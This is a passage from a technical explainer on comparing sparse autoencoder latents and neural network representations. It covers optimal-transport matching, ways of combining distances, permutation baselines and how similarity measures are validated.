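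Unstable latents also matter less individually. Masking unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than masking stable ones, even with four times as many unstable latents masked to compensate for their lower frequency. Counting every latent equally can therefore make two SAEs look more different than they are in the latents that contribute most.

### A transport plan between dictionaries

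Suvorikova and colleagues address splitting by letting a latent have several partial counterparts, and unequal importance by giving stronger latents more weight. Their method is a form of optimal transport, like the Wasserstein distance between two features, but it moves weight between latents instead of inputs.

1. Compute each latent's *energy*, the average of its squared activation, and divide by the total for its dictionary. This gives weights $a_j$ for one dictionary and $b_k$ for the other.
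2. Set the cost of moving weight from latent *j* to latent *k* to $c_{jk} = 2 - 2\rho_{jk}$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity.
3. Find the plan *P* that moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other at the lowest cost, with a small penalty on concentrated plans:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, ab^\top), \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

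The distance between the dictionaries is the total cost, $\sum c_{jk}P_{jk}$. Each latent's part of that sum is its contribution to the difference.

If two dictionaries have the same number of latents, all weights are equal and ε is 0, the best one-to-one assignment is also an optimal plan. Unequal weights change the result. Suppose P has 80% of the energy in its dictionary and Q has 20%, while X and Y have 50% each. If we treat the scores in the earlier table as activation similarities and set ε to 0, the optimal plan moves all of Q's weight to X and divides P's between X (0.3) and Y (0.5). The total cost is 0.258, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.871.

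For an isolated split, the plan recovers each part's share of the original latent. In the earlier example, a latent with activations (1, 2, 3, 4) splits into one active on the first two inputs and one active on the last two. Their energies are 1.25 and 6.25, so the plan moves 17% of the original's weight to the first and 83% to the second. A researcher can read off these shares without choosing a threshold.

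The plan treats absorption similarly. Suppose a general latent has 80% of the energy and a specific one has 20%. In the other dictionary, a single latent has absorbed the specific latent and a quarter of the general latent's energy. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, the plan moves 75% of the general latent's weight to its reduced counterpart. The other 25% goes to the absorbing latent, as does all of the specific latent's weight. Both results assume that no other latents are involved. In a full dictionary, some of the weight may go to other latents that are closer.

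#### What the plan showed

For example, two SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, the very small language model discussed earlier, each had a latent that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan moved 98.75% of one latent's weight to the other, but this was only 54.76% of the weight the other received. The ratio of these percentages implies that the receiving latent's share of its dictionary's energy was about 1.8 times the first latent's share of its own. A one-to-one match would not show this difference.

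However, a large fraction does not prove that two latents are similar. The plan has to move all the weight, so most of the weight of a latent with no good counterpart may still go to one poor match. The transport cost of the match therefore needs to be checked too. Suvorikova and colleagues also warn that the fractions do not show that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

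They repeated the comparison on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. They grouped the latents by their energy on neutral text. The strongest latents, with 50% of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, with 10%, accounted for 28–40%. This agrees with the finding that rare latents are less consistent, although low energy can also result from weak activations. The energy and cost percentages are not exactly comparable, because the researchers measured the cost on stories about animals and families, where some latents may have been more active than on the neutral text.

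The weighting can also change a conclusion. On TinyStories-1M, the cost was 2.6% higher for family stories than for animal stories. This difference was 15 standard errors from zero, but only 1.5 with equal weights. The difference did not replicate on the other models. In a test with ten training runs for each of the three, every confidence interval included zero.

The penalty ε makes the plan unique and fast to compute, but it spreads weight to poorer matches, so even comparing an SAE with itself gives a positive cost. Correcting for this hardly changed the difference between topics for ε up to 0.3 but reduced it by about 75% at 0.6. Results with different values of ε are therefore not directly comparable.

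### Matching latents across models

Decoder directions from two models don't share a space, so researchers usually match latents by their activations on the same text. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a different architecture. It uses SAEs with 24,576 latents for each of 12 layers in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, and records their activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, it then takes the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent. This is nearest-neighbour matching, so several Pythia latents can have the same counterpart.

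With almost 590,000 candidates, rare latents can have moderately high scores by chance. Suppose a Pythia latent and every Mamba latent are each active on five random tokens, always with equal strength. About 15 Mamba latents would then share at least one token with the Pythia latent, and a single shared token gives a correlation of 0.2. Repeating the search with one model's token positions shuffled gives a suitable baseline, because shuffling preserves how often each latent is active but removes any real relationship between the two models' latents.

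In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues (2024) pair latents across models, then compare the arrangement of the paired latents' weight vectors. They use SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, to test whether latents that are close together in one model have counterparts that are close together in the other. They also apply the test to groups of latents with related meanings, such as emotions.

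Kornblith and colleagues' result about CCA still applies to small groups of latents, with the paired latents taking the place of inputs. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, two unrelated sets of vectors can score a perfect 1. Reducing the vectors to a few main directions lowers this risk, but only if there are many more pairs than remaining directions. Comparing the score with that of randomly shuffled pairs would show how much of it depends on the matching.

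Researchers can also compare SAEs across models without pairing latents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) trained SAEs on a range of image and text models, then compared which inputs each model represents as similar. The models usually agreed more when compared using SAE activations instead of the original activations. This suggests that different models represent some of the same properties, but it does not identify which latent in one model corresponds to which in another. Two SAEs could agree closely on which inputs are similar even if one had split many of the other's latents into several.

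## Combining several distances

Each measure covered so far misses some difference that another detects. IoU gives A and B a distance of zero even though their activation strengths differ. The cosine of two activation patterns can be high for latents that push the output in opposite directions. Decoder cosine compares output directions but, according to *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), does not test whether two latents are active on the same text or whether one affects the other.

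*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE may place a decoder direction correctly even though its latent hardly ever fires, because other latents are nearly always active instead. Across two SAEs, the decoder direction's cosine similarity to the target direction correlated at 0.66 with how specific the effect of removing the latent was, so it accounted for less than half of the variance in specificity.

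Combining measures can close such gaps, but it requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Suppose the visualizations of A, B and C show recognizable objects instead of stripes, with the invented image distances below. The activation distance is the angle between two activation patterns divided by 90°.

| Pair | Image distance | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.18 |
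| A and C | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A's nearest neighbour is C by image distance and B by activation distance.

### Combination rules

The most common way to combine distances is a *weighted sum*, $D = \sum_k w_k d_k$. A sum of metrics with positive weights is itself a metric. It is zero only if every distance is zero, so it distinguishes two features if any one of the measures does. But a small distance on one measure can offset a large one on another.

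Taking the *maximum* prevents this, since two features are then close only if they are close under every measure. The maximum of several metrics is also a metric. However, a single noisy measure can determine the result.

The *minimum* is small if any one measure puts two features close together, and it can violate the triangle inequality. In the example, the minimum is 0.18 for A and B, 0.30 for A and C, and 0.60 for B and C, which is more than the sum of the other two.

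A *product of similarities* is high only if every similarity is high, and it is zero if any of them is zero. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1 and one minus each satisfies the triangle inequality, then one minus their product does too. A product can also be a meaningful similarity in itself. For example, the decoder cosine times the activation cosine is the cosine between two latents' contributions to the layer, as explained earlier.

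Another option is to set a *threshold for each measure* and require a pair to pass all of them. This gives a yes or no instead of a distance, so a pair that fails narrowly counts the same as one that is far apart on every measure. If the threshold is the same for every measure, the rule is equivalent to a threshold on the largest distance. With a threshold of 0.5, neither B nor C matches A, because B narrowly fails on image distance and C on activation distance.

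### Scale as a hidden weight

A plain average of the two distances is 0.37 for A and B and 0.43 for A and C, so B is A's nearest neighbour. The average doesn't treat the two distances equally, because they vary over different ranges. Activation distance runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for features that are never active together. If two images of the same feature are typically 0.25 apart and images of unrelated features 0.65 apart, image distances vary over a range of only about 0.40.

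To give both distances the same range, subtract 0.25 from each image distance and divide by 0.40. Same-feature pairs now score 0 and unrelated pairs 1. The image distance becomes 0.75 for A and B and 0.125 for A and C, and the averages become 0.47 and 0.34. C is now nearest. The maximum and the product reverse in the same way:

| Rule | A and B, original | A and C, original | A and B, rescaled | A and C, rescaled |
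|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Maximum distance | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Product of similarities | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The scale of each distance therefore acts as a hidden weight, even in a simple average. Dividing the image distance by 0.40 multiplies its influence by 2.5, which gives the same ranking as weighting the original image distance at 71% and the activation distance at 29%. The nearest neighbour changes at an image weight of about 60%.

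The subtraction does not affect rankings by weighted sum, since it lowers every pair's total by the same amount. But it can break the triangle inequality, because it removes the constant twice from a two-step detour and only once from the direct distance. In the example, the rescaled image distance from B to C is 0.875, the same as the detour through A, so subtracting more than 0.25 would have violated the inequality. If a program needs a metric, dividing without subtracting is safer.

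*Min-max rescaling* is a common alternative that needs no baselines. It maps the smallest distance in the data to 0 and the largest to 1. Rescaling both distances across the three pairs gives averages of 0.42 for A and B and 0.38 for A and C, so C is narrowly the nearest to A. But the result depends on the most extreme pairs. Adding one more pair, with an image distance of 0.90 and an activation distance inside the existing range, changes the averages to 0.21 and 0.38. This makes B the nearest again, even though A, B and C are unchanged.

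### Requiring encoder and decoder matches to agree

The most widely used combination among SAE researchers is a strict rule for shared latents, which Jedryszek and Crook took from Paulo and Belrose. A latent counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder matches agree and both cosines are above 0.7.

This rule can change which training recipe looks better. Jedryszek and Crook compared SAEs trained on handwritten digits with and without a penalty on large squared weights. Under the looser test, which counts a latent as matched if it has any decoder cosine above 0.7, the penalty lowered the share of matched latents from 48% to 43%. It also lowered the average of each latent's highest cosine from 0.48 to 0.39. Under the strict rule, the penalty raised the share of matched latents from 1.7% to 12.5%. Latents that collapsed during training may explain part of the drops in the decoder figures,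 but a reader who saw only those figures would conclude that the penalty made features less reproducible.

The strict rule combines two conditions, and one can hold without the other. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) reported them separately in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of inputs.

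| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

If the encoder and decoder matches give a latent the same partner, that partner is only the best one available. For example, if a latent's encoder and decoder cosines are both 0.3 with one candidate and 0.1 with all the others, the two matches will probably agree even though no candidate is close. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6 in which both matches linked a latent for medical words to one for mathematical expressions and code.

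The agreement figures may also be higher than they would be for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs, including one with an average cosine below 0.2, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance in dictionaries with thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same random weights.

### Double counting

Adding a measure that largely repeats another also changes the weights. Suppose the rescaled average in the running example also includes a third distance, the angle based on Pearson correlation. This angle, divided by a right angle, is 0.22 for A and B and 0.69 for A and C. The average of the three distances is then 0.38 for A and B and 0.46 for A and C, so B replaces C as A's nearest neighbour. The Pearson angle adds little new information, but it raises the weight of activation patterns to two thirds.

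One remedy is to average the two activation distances first and then average the result with the image distance. The combined distance is then 0.48 between A and B and 0.37 between A and C, so C is again nearest to A.

The usual check for redundancy is to compute every measure on many pairs and correlate the results. For example, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) took 500 random pairs of neurons from the last layer of ResNet-50 and correlated the similarity of the neurons' ten most activating images with the similarity of their automatically generated text labels. The correlation was 0.44, so neither similarity could replace the other. However, most random pairs are unrelated, and two measures may agree much more or less closely among near-duplicates. Repeating the check on close pairs is therefore worthwhile, since those are usually the pairs that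 matter.

#### From 23 metrics to three

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the same check to choose among 23 scores, many of them highly correlated. The scores measure how well the tokens that one latent promotes fit together rather than comparing two latents, but the selection problem is the same. Liu and Deng kept three scores: how similarly the top tokens are spelled, how similar their vectors are in the language model, and how strongly the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the average Spearman correlations between these three, ignoring sign, were between 0.53 and 0.69, so they still overlap considerably.

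A latent had to pass all three cutoffs, each set at the median score for one chosen layer. At that layer, 12.5% of latents would pass if the scores were independent, and 50% if they were interchangeable. On average over all layers of Gemma-2-9B, 25.6% passed. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, this average fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. The pattern across layers changed much less, and its correlation with the original pattern was at least 0.95 at every cutoff they tried.

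Two of their supporting arguments are weaker than they look. They report that dropping any of the three scores raised the pass rate, and take this as confirmation that the scores complement each other. But removing a condition can never lower the pass rate, and removing one based on random numbers would also raise it. They also had a language model judge whether a latent's top tokens shared a meaning, and its judgments closely matched the rule's results (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the test covered only latents that passed all three conditions or failed all three, so it left out every latent on which the scores disagreed, where a combined rule is most likely to go wrong.

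#### Redundancy depends on the data

Whether two measures are interchangeable can depend on the dataset. In *Compressed Feature Quality Assessment*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported squared error, cosine similarity and CKA side by side for compressed activations of the vision model DINOv2. They compressed each set of activations at ten levels and correlated each measure with the resulting drop in the model's performance.

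With a conventional compression program, squared error, cosine and CKA each had an absolute Spearman correlation of about 0.91 with damage to image classification. Heavier compression worsened all three together, so any one of them would have been enough. With a neural network trained to compress activations for that task, the correlations were 0.13 for squared error, 0.61 for cosine and 0.34 for CKA. With another learned compressor, on a task that labels every pixel, all three absolute correlations were below 0.1. A weighted sum of three nearly uninformative measures is unlikely to do much better.

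### Learned weights

If some pairs are known to represent the same feature and others are known to be unrelated, one can fit the weights to separate the two groups. LPIPS similarly fits its channel weights to human judgments of image similarity. The weights can also come from the feature itself, as in the neuron-specific image similarity of Lappe and colleagues, where most image features had almost no influence.

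Fitting can correct for redundancy automatically. Suppose one distance separates the two groups by 2 standard deviations and another by 1, and the distances have a correlation of *r* within each group. The best linear weights, for distances measured in standard deviations, are then in the ratio

$$w_1 : w_2 = (2 - r) : (1 - 2r)$$

If the distances are uncorrelated, the first gets twice the weight of the second. If their correlation *r* is 0.5, the second gets no weight, because it adds no useful information to the first. At higher correlations, its weight becomes negative, so a larger difference on that measure makes two features count as closer. This can improve separation, but the sum may no longer be a metric. Restricting the weights to non-negative values, as in LPIPS, avoids this problem.

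Researchers might adjust the weights until they get the answer they expect. In the running example, anyone who believes that A and C are the same feature can make them nearest neighbours by giving the original image distance a weight above 60%. Fitting the weights on one set of pairs and testing them on another guards against this, provided the test pairs aren't used to choose the measures or their scales either.

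### Merging whole tables of similarities

*Similarity Network Fusion* (SNF), a method from biology, combines measures without setting an explicit weight for each. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied it to seven measures of similarity between whole networks, including CKA, RSA and Procrustes.

1. For each measure, convert the similarities into distances by subtracting them from 1.
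2. Convert each distance into a link strength using a bell-shaped curve, whose width and height differ from pair to pair. The width depends on how far each of the two networks is from its five nearest neighbours, and on the distance itself. A wider curve has a lower peak.
3. For each measure *v*, make a full table $P^{(v)}$ of link strengths and a sparse table $S^{(v)}$ with only the links to nearest neighbours.
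4. Repeatedly update each full table using the average of the other measures' tables:

$$P^{(v)} \leftarrow S^{(v)} \left( \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{u \ne v} P^{(u)} \right) S^{(v)\top}$$

5. Average the *m* updated tables.

In step 4, two networks become more similar under one measure if their neighbours are similar under the others. *Community Detection in Multimodal Data* (2025) describes this as merging several nearest-neighbour networks through the neighbours they share. Because the curve's width adapts to the distances and SNF normalizes the link strengths before updating them, multiplying all of one measure's distances by a constant has no effect, although adding a constant does.

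Wu and colleagues tested SNF on 35 image models from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels. They scored each measure by how many standard deviations separated the average similarity within families from the average similarity between families. SNF scored 12.42, compared with 3.95 for RSA, the best single measure, and 1.02 for the worst. SNF also scored higher than a plain average of the seven measures, which were first put on a common scale by min-max rescaling.

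Some of this gain may come from SNF's updating rather than from combining different information. Spreading similarity through nearest neighbours tightens groups, probably even with a single measure. The seven measures also overlap. Wu and colleagues note that RSA and linear CKA are mathematically equivalent with suitable centering, so a plain average counts nearly the same information twice. SNF does not explicitly correct for this either.

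SNF is less suitable for judging one pair of features. The fused similarity of two features depends on all the others in the collection, so adding a feature can change the similarity of an existing pair. Wu and colleagues recommend SNF for finding broad groups, and say that the individual measures are still necessary to understand why two networks are similar.

### Image and activation distances in one measure

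No established measure seems to add a distance between two features' visualizations to a distance between their activation patterns. Researchers who want such a sum would therefore have to choose the weights themselves.

The closest existing measure is probably the EA distance of Bykov and colleagues. It uses images only to choose the test inputs and computes the distance from activations alone, so the two do not have to be weighted against each other. But because it does not measure how similar the images look, it cannot show that two features look similar to a person but activate differently.

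### Reporting a profile

The simplest way to avoid choosing weights is to report the distances separately. In the rescaled example, A and B have an image distance of 0.75 and an activation distance of 0.18, which average to 0.47. A pair that is moderately different on both measures, at 0.47 each, would have the same average. The average alone therefore doesn't show that A and B respond to nearly the same probe inputs but have very different visualizations. This mismatch is worth investigating because it might mean that one visualization is misleading, or that the probe set lacks the inputs that would separate the two features.

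*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports such a profile for SAE latents. It plots each latent from the public Gemma Scope collection by its decoder and encoder similarity to the closest latent in a newly trained SAE on each measure, and uses colour to show whether both measures pick the same latent. Most latents with high decoder similarity also had high encoder similarity, but a smaller group matched different latents on the two measures. Klindt and colleagues likewise reported their colour, LPIPS and label results separately.

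One drawback of a profile is that it doesn't rank pairs. If one pair is closer on one measure and another pair is closer on the other, as with A's two neighbours, the reader has to decide which difference matters more. Clustering and nearest-neighbour search also need a single number for each pair.

### Choosing and reporting weights

When a single number is necessary, the following procedure makes the choice of weights visible:

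1. Write down the question, and leave out measures that do not bear on it. A search for duplicate latents in one SAE may not need visualizations at all.
2. Convert every score into a distance, using the same type of conversion where possible.
3. Correlate the distances over many pairs, including close ones, and put measures that mostly repeat each other into groups.
4. Rescale each distance using the typical values for same-feature and unrelated pairs.
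5. Average within groups, then give every group the same weight unless there are enough labelled pairs to fit the weights. Fix them before looking at the pairs of interest.
6. Vary the weights and note where the conclusion changes.
7. Publish the separate distances, the rescaling constants and the weights along with the combined distance.

For the running example, researchers might report that C is A's nearest neighbour when the rescaled distances are weighted equally (0.34, compared with 0.47 for B), and for any image weight above 38%. They would also give the original distances, so that a reader who trusts the activation patterns more than the visualizations can see that B would be nearest with an image weight of 30%.

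## Checking that a distance measures what it should

The rescaling in the last example relied on knowing that images of the same feature were typically 0.25 apart and images of unrelated features 0.65 apart. In practice, researchers have to measure both values. Without them, they can't tell whether a distance of 0.30 indicates a near-duplicate or is typical of unrelated features.

### Two baselines

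The same-feature baseline is the distance between repeats of the same feature. A repeat can be a visualization made from new starting noise, a set of top images taken from the other half of the image pool, or a latent's counterpart in a second training run. Activation patterns need the counterpart from a second run, because a latent's pattern on a given probe set is at distance zero from itself. Choosing the most similar latent as the counterpart makes this baseline too small. Matching latents on half of the inputs and measuring the distance on the other half removes part of that bias.

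The baseline for unrelated features can come from random pairs of features in the same layer, or from shuffling the inputs of one feature. As with overlap scores, random pairs tend to score higher than shuffled ones. Suppose shuffled pairs have an average cosine of 0.02 and random pairs average 0.15. Two features with a cosine of 0.16 are then related in some way, but barely more alike than the average pair in that layer.

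The spread of each baseline matters as much as its average. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for distances between images of the same feature and 0.10 for distances between images of unrelated features. The distance between A and C, 0.30, is one standard deviation above the same-feature average, so their images differ about as much as two images of one feature often do. The distance between A and B, 0.55, is six standard deviations above the same-feature average and only one below the unrelated average.

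### A permutation test

A permutation test measures how high a score gets by chance:

1. Compute the score for the two features on the probe set.
2. Shuffle the order of one feature's activations, so that each input is paired with an activation from a random input.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by *K* + 1. The result is the *p*-value.

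With the six inputs of the running example, we can list every possible shuffle instead of sampling. A, B and C each contain a 3, a 4 and four zeros, so there are 30 distinct arrangements, and every pair of features has the same set of shuffled cosines:

| Cosine after shuffling | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements out of 30 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

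With only six inputs, even the cosine of 0.96 between A and B has a *p*-value of 2/30, or 0.07, just above the usual 5% level. The *p*-values are 0.20 for A and C and 0.47 for B and C. Adding 54 inputs on which no feature is active leaves all three cosines unchanged but lowers the *p*-values to 0.0006, 0.017 and just under 0.05. They fall because two rare features are much less likely to coincide by chance among 60 inputs than among six.

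A *p*-value does not show how far a score exceeds chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, therefore convert the score into a calibrated one:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1, and τ is the level that shuffled pairs exceed in only 5% of trials. If τ is 0.38, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.02/0.62, or 0.03, so it means very little. If τ is 0.05, the same score becomes 0.37. Gröger and colleagues found that τ stabilized after about 50 shuffles, but they recommend at least 200 because the calibrated scores needed more shuffles to stabilize.

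#### Shuffling documents instead of words

The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is false for words from the same document. Suppose a probe set has 100 documents of 100 words, and each of two features is active on every word of ten documents. The features share two of those documents, while chance would give one on average. If we shuffle individual words, the expected overlap is 100 words with a standard deviation of 9, so the actual overlap of 200 words is 11 standard deviations above the expected value. If we shuffle whole documents, 26% of shuffles have at least as much overlap.

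Only the second result is meaningful, because each feature has only ten independent values, not a thousand. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind for grouped data. Shuffling words only within each document instead tests whether two features activate on the same words inside a document, regardless of whether they tend to activate in the same documents.

### Searching for the best match

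Comparisons between whole networks often report the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, which tends to increase with the number of pairs. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for the smaller networks and 3.5 for the larger ones. If unrelated networks scored 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest scores would be about 0.35 and 0.37. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this increase but does not remove it.

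Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem. At the 5% level, about seven of 144 unrelated pairs would still have a calibrated score above zero, and the maximum would be one of those scores. The remedy is to repeat the entire search after each shuffle, with the same shuffle applied to every layer of one network, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

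#### Which claims of convergence survive

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. The original evidence included similarity scores that rose with the capability of the language model.

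The new analysis used 1,024 images with matching texts and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each pair, it took the highest score over all layers. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with language-model capability before and after calibration. The nearest-neighbour measure lists each input's *k* closest inputs in each of the two layers and averages the proportion that the two lists share.

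| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Part of the original CKA trend came from CKA's bias with few samples, since more capable models tend to have wider layers. Debiasing corrects for that, so the remaining trend of 0.65 in debiased CKA presumably came mostly from the search over layers.

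Nearest-neighbour scores have almost no such bias. The overlap expected by chance depends only on the length of the lists and the number of inputs, as it does for random lists of top examples. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is 0.01 for layers of any width. Calibration therefore subtracts very little and could hardly have changed the trend.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between close neighbours also showed no alignment after calibration, so these distances don't seem to converge either.

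The evidence that global similarity rises with capability is therefore much weaker than it first looked, although correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remain. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled pairs on both kinds of measure.

### How noise and training data affect repeats

The same-feature baseline also depends on how the networks were trained. Umar and Laio trained pairs of networks on separate, noisy samples from the same source. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between the directions that the two networks learn:

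$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}} \;\;(\alpha > 1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha\,\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{1 - \alpha}} \;\;(\alpha < 1)$$

SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training targets, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. At an SNR of 1, the correlation is 0.17 when α is 0.5, falls towards zero as α approaches 1, then rises to 0.50 when α is 2 and 0.80 when α is 5. At an SNR of 10, the correlation is 0.91 when α is 2.

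The derivation assumes that both training sets vary along the same directions, but its predictions matched simulations. In nonlinear networks and image classifiers too, less noise always increased the similarity, while more data could decrease it before increasing it. Two runs may therefore differ because the data were too noisy to determine what they learned. Such runs would look unrelated against a baseline from well-trained networks, so the repeated runs used for the baseline should have the same amount and quality of training data as the networks being compared.

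### Sensitivity and specificity

A good distance should increase when a change affects what a network does (*sensitivity*) and stay small when it doesn't (*specificity*). In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested three measures for both properties: linear CKA, the squared Procrustes distance, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity.

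One specificity test used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seeds. Layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. PWCCA failed this test because it placed layer 7 closer to every other layer in its own model than to its counterpart. CKA distinguished the counterpart from layers only three away, and Procrustes did so for layers four or five away.

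To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two models trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to recognize positive and negative film reviews from the remaining activations. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

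| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the seed baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did best on the first test and worst on the second, as its emphasis on dominant directions would suggest.

#### Comparing distances with behaviour

The first test assumes that networks with different seeds are essentially the same, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues instead took the best-performing network as a reference and measured how much every other network differed from it in representation and in accuracy. A distance measure's score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences.

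| What varies between networks | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film-review probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film-review probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat word-matching shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
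| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The results in the third row count partly in PWCCA's favor. Those 100 networks started from the same pretrained model and performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against PWCCA in the first test therefore reflected real differences. A same-feature baseline from retrained networks may also include real differences, which would make it too large.

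Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, though its average over the language tests (0.580) was only slightly above CKA's (0.557). None of the measures worked well in the last two rows.

These tests covered few architectures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, applies six tests to 24 measures on language, vision and graph data. It does not vary the preprocessing or the settings of each measure. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses ReSi to test new measures, reports that the benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven datasets, with ten training seeds each, and that a measure's performance depends strongly on the task. Ten networks give 45 pairs per setting, so a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of at least 0.15, and a small lead in one setting is not a reason to prefer a measure.

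#### Applying the tests to features

The same approach works for single features. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vector leaves the SAE's output unchanged, so a distance with good specificity should not change either. Activation cosine passes this test, but soft IoU fails it. To test sensitivity, one can move a growing share of a feature's activation to other inputs and check that the distance from the original rises at each step.

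Another way to test a distance between whole layers is to delete units. Bertram and colleagues did this with recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, comparing subsets of neurons with the full population. RSA and CKA stayed near maximum similarity even when the subset contained only 5% of the neurons, chosen at random.

### External standards and why they conflict

Sensitivity and specificity tests need outside evidence of which features are alike. The main sources of this evidence are human judgments, known labels and the effects of removing a feature.

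Human judgments are a suitable check for distances between images meant for people to look at. Known labels are available mainly for output units, as in the comparison of DORA's distances with WordNet, and for artificial data with planted features, but hidden units have none. Checks based on removal effects need no labels, but their results depend on which output is measured and what else is active in the network.

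These standards can disagree even if each one is measured perfectly. Suppose a layer contains two identical features for dogs, and the next layer uses only the larger of the two activations. People would call the features duplicates. But removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless when judged by removal, and the cosine between their effects is undefined. Removing both at once would show their effect. The standards can also disagree when people give two features the same label, "dog", although one affects the network's choice of breed and the other affects its choice between indoor and outdoor scenes.

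Behaviour is also an imperfect standard for checking distances between whole networks. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. But networks with the same outputs can have different representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), by Almudévar and Ortega, found this asymmetry in experiments. As their similarity measure approached 1, so did the probability that the two networks' accuracies were within about 5% of each other. But accuracies were often this close even when the representations had little in common.

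Networks that behave differently are a fair test of a distance's sensitivity, but networks that behave the same are a poor test of its specificity because they can still differ internally. The digit classifiers of Bertram and colleagues were equally accurate, but the networks with specialized units used more class-specific pathways. A distance that separates these networks detects a real difference, but a benchmark based only on accuracy would count that as an error.

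### Uncertainty from the probe set

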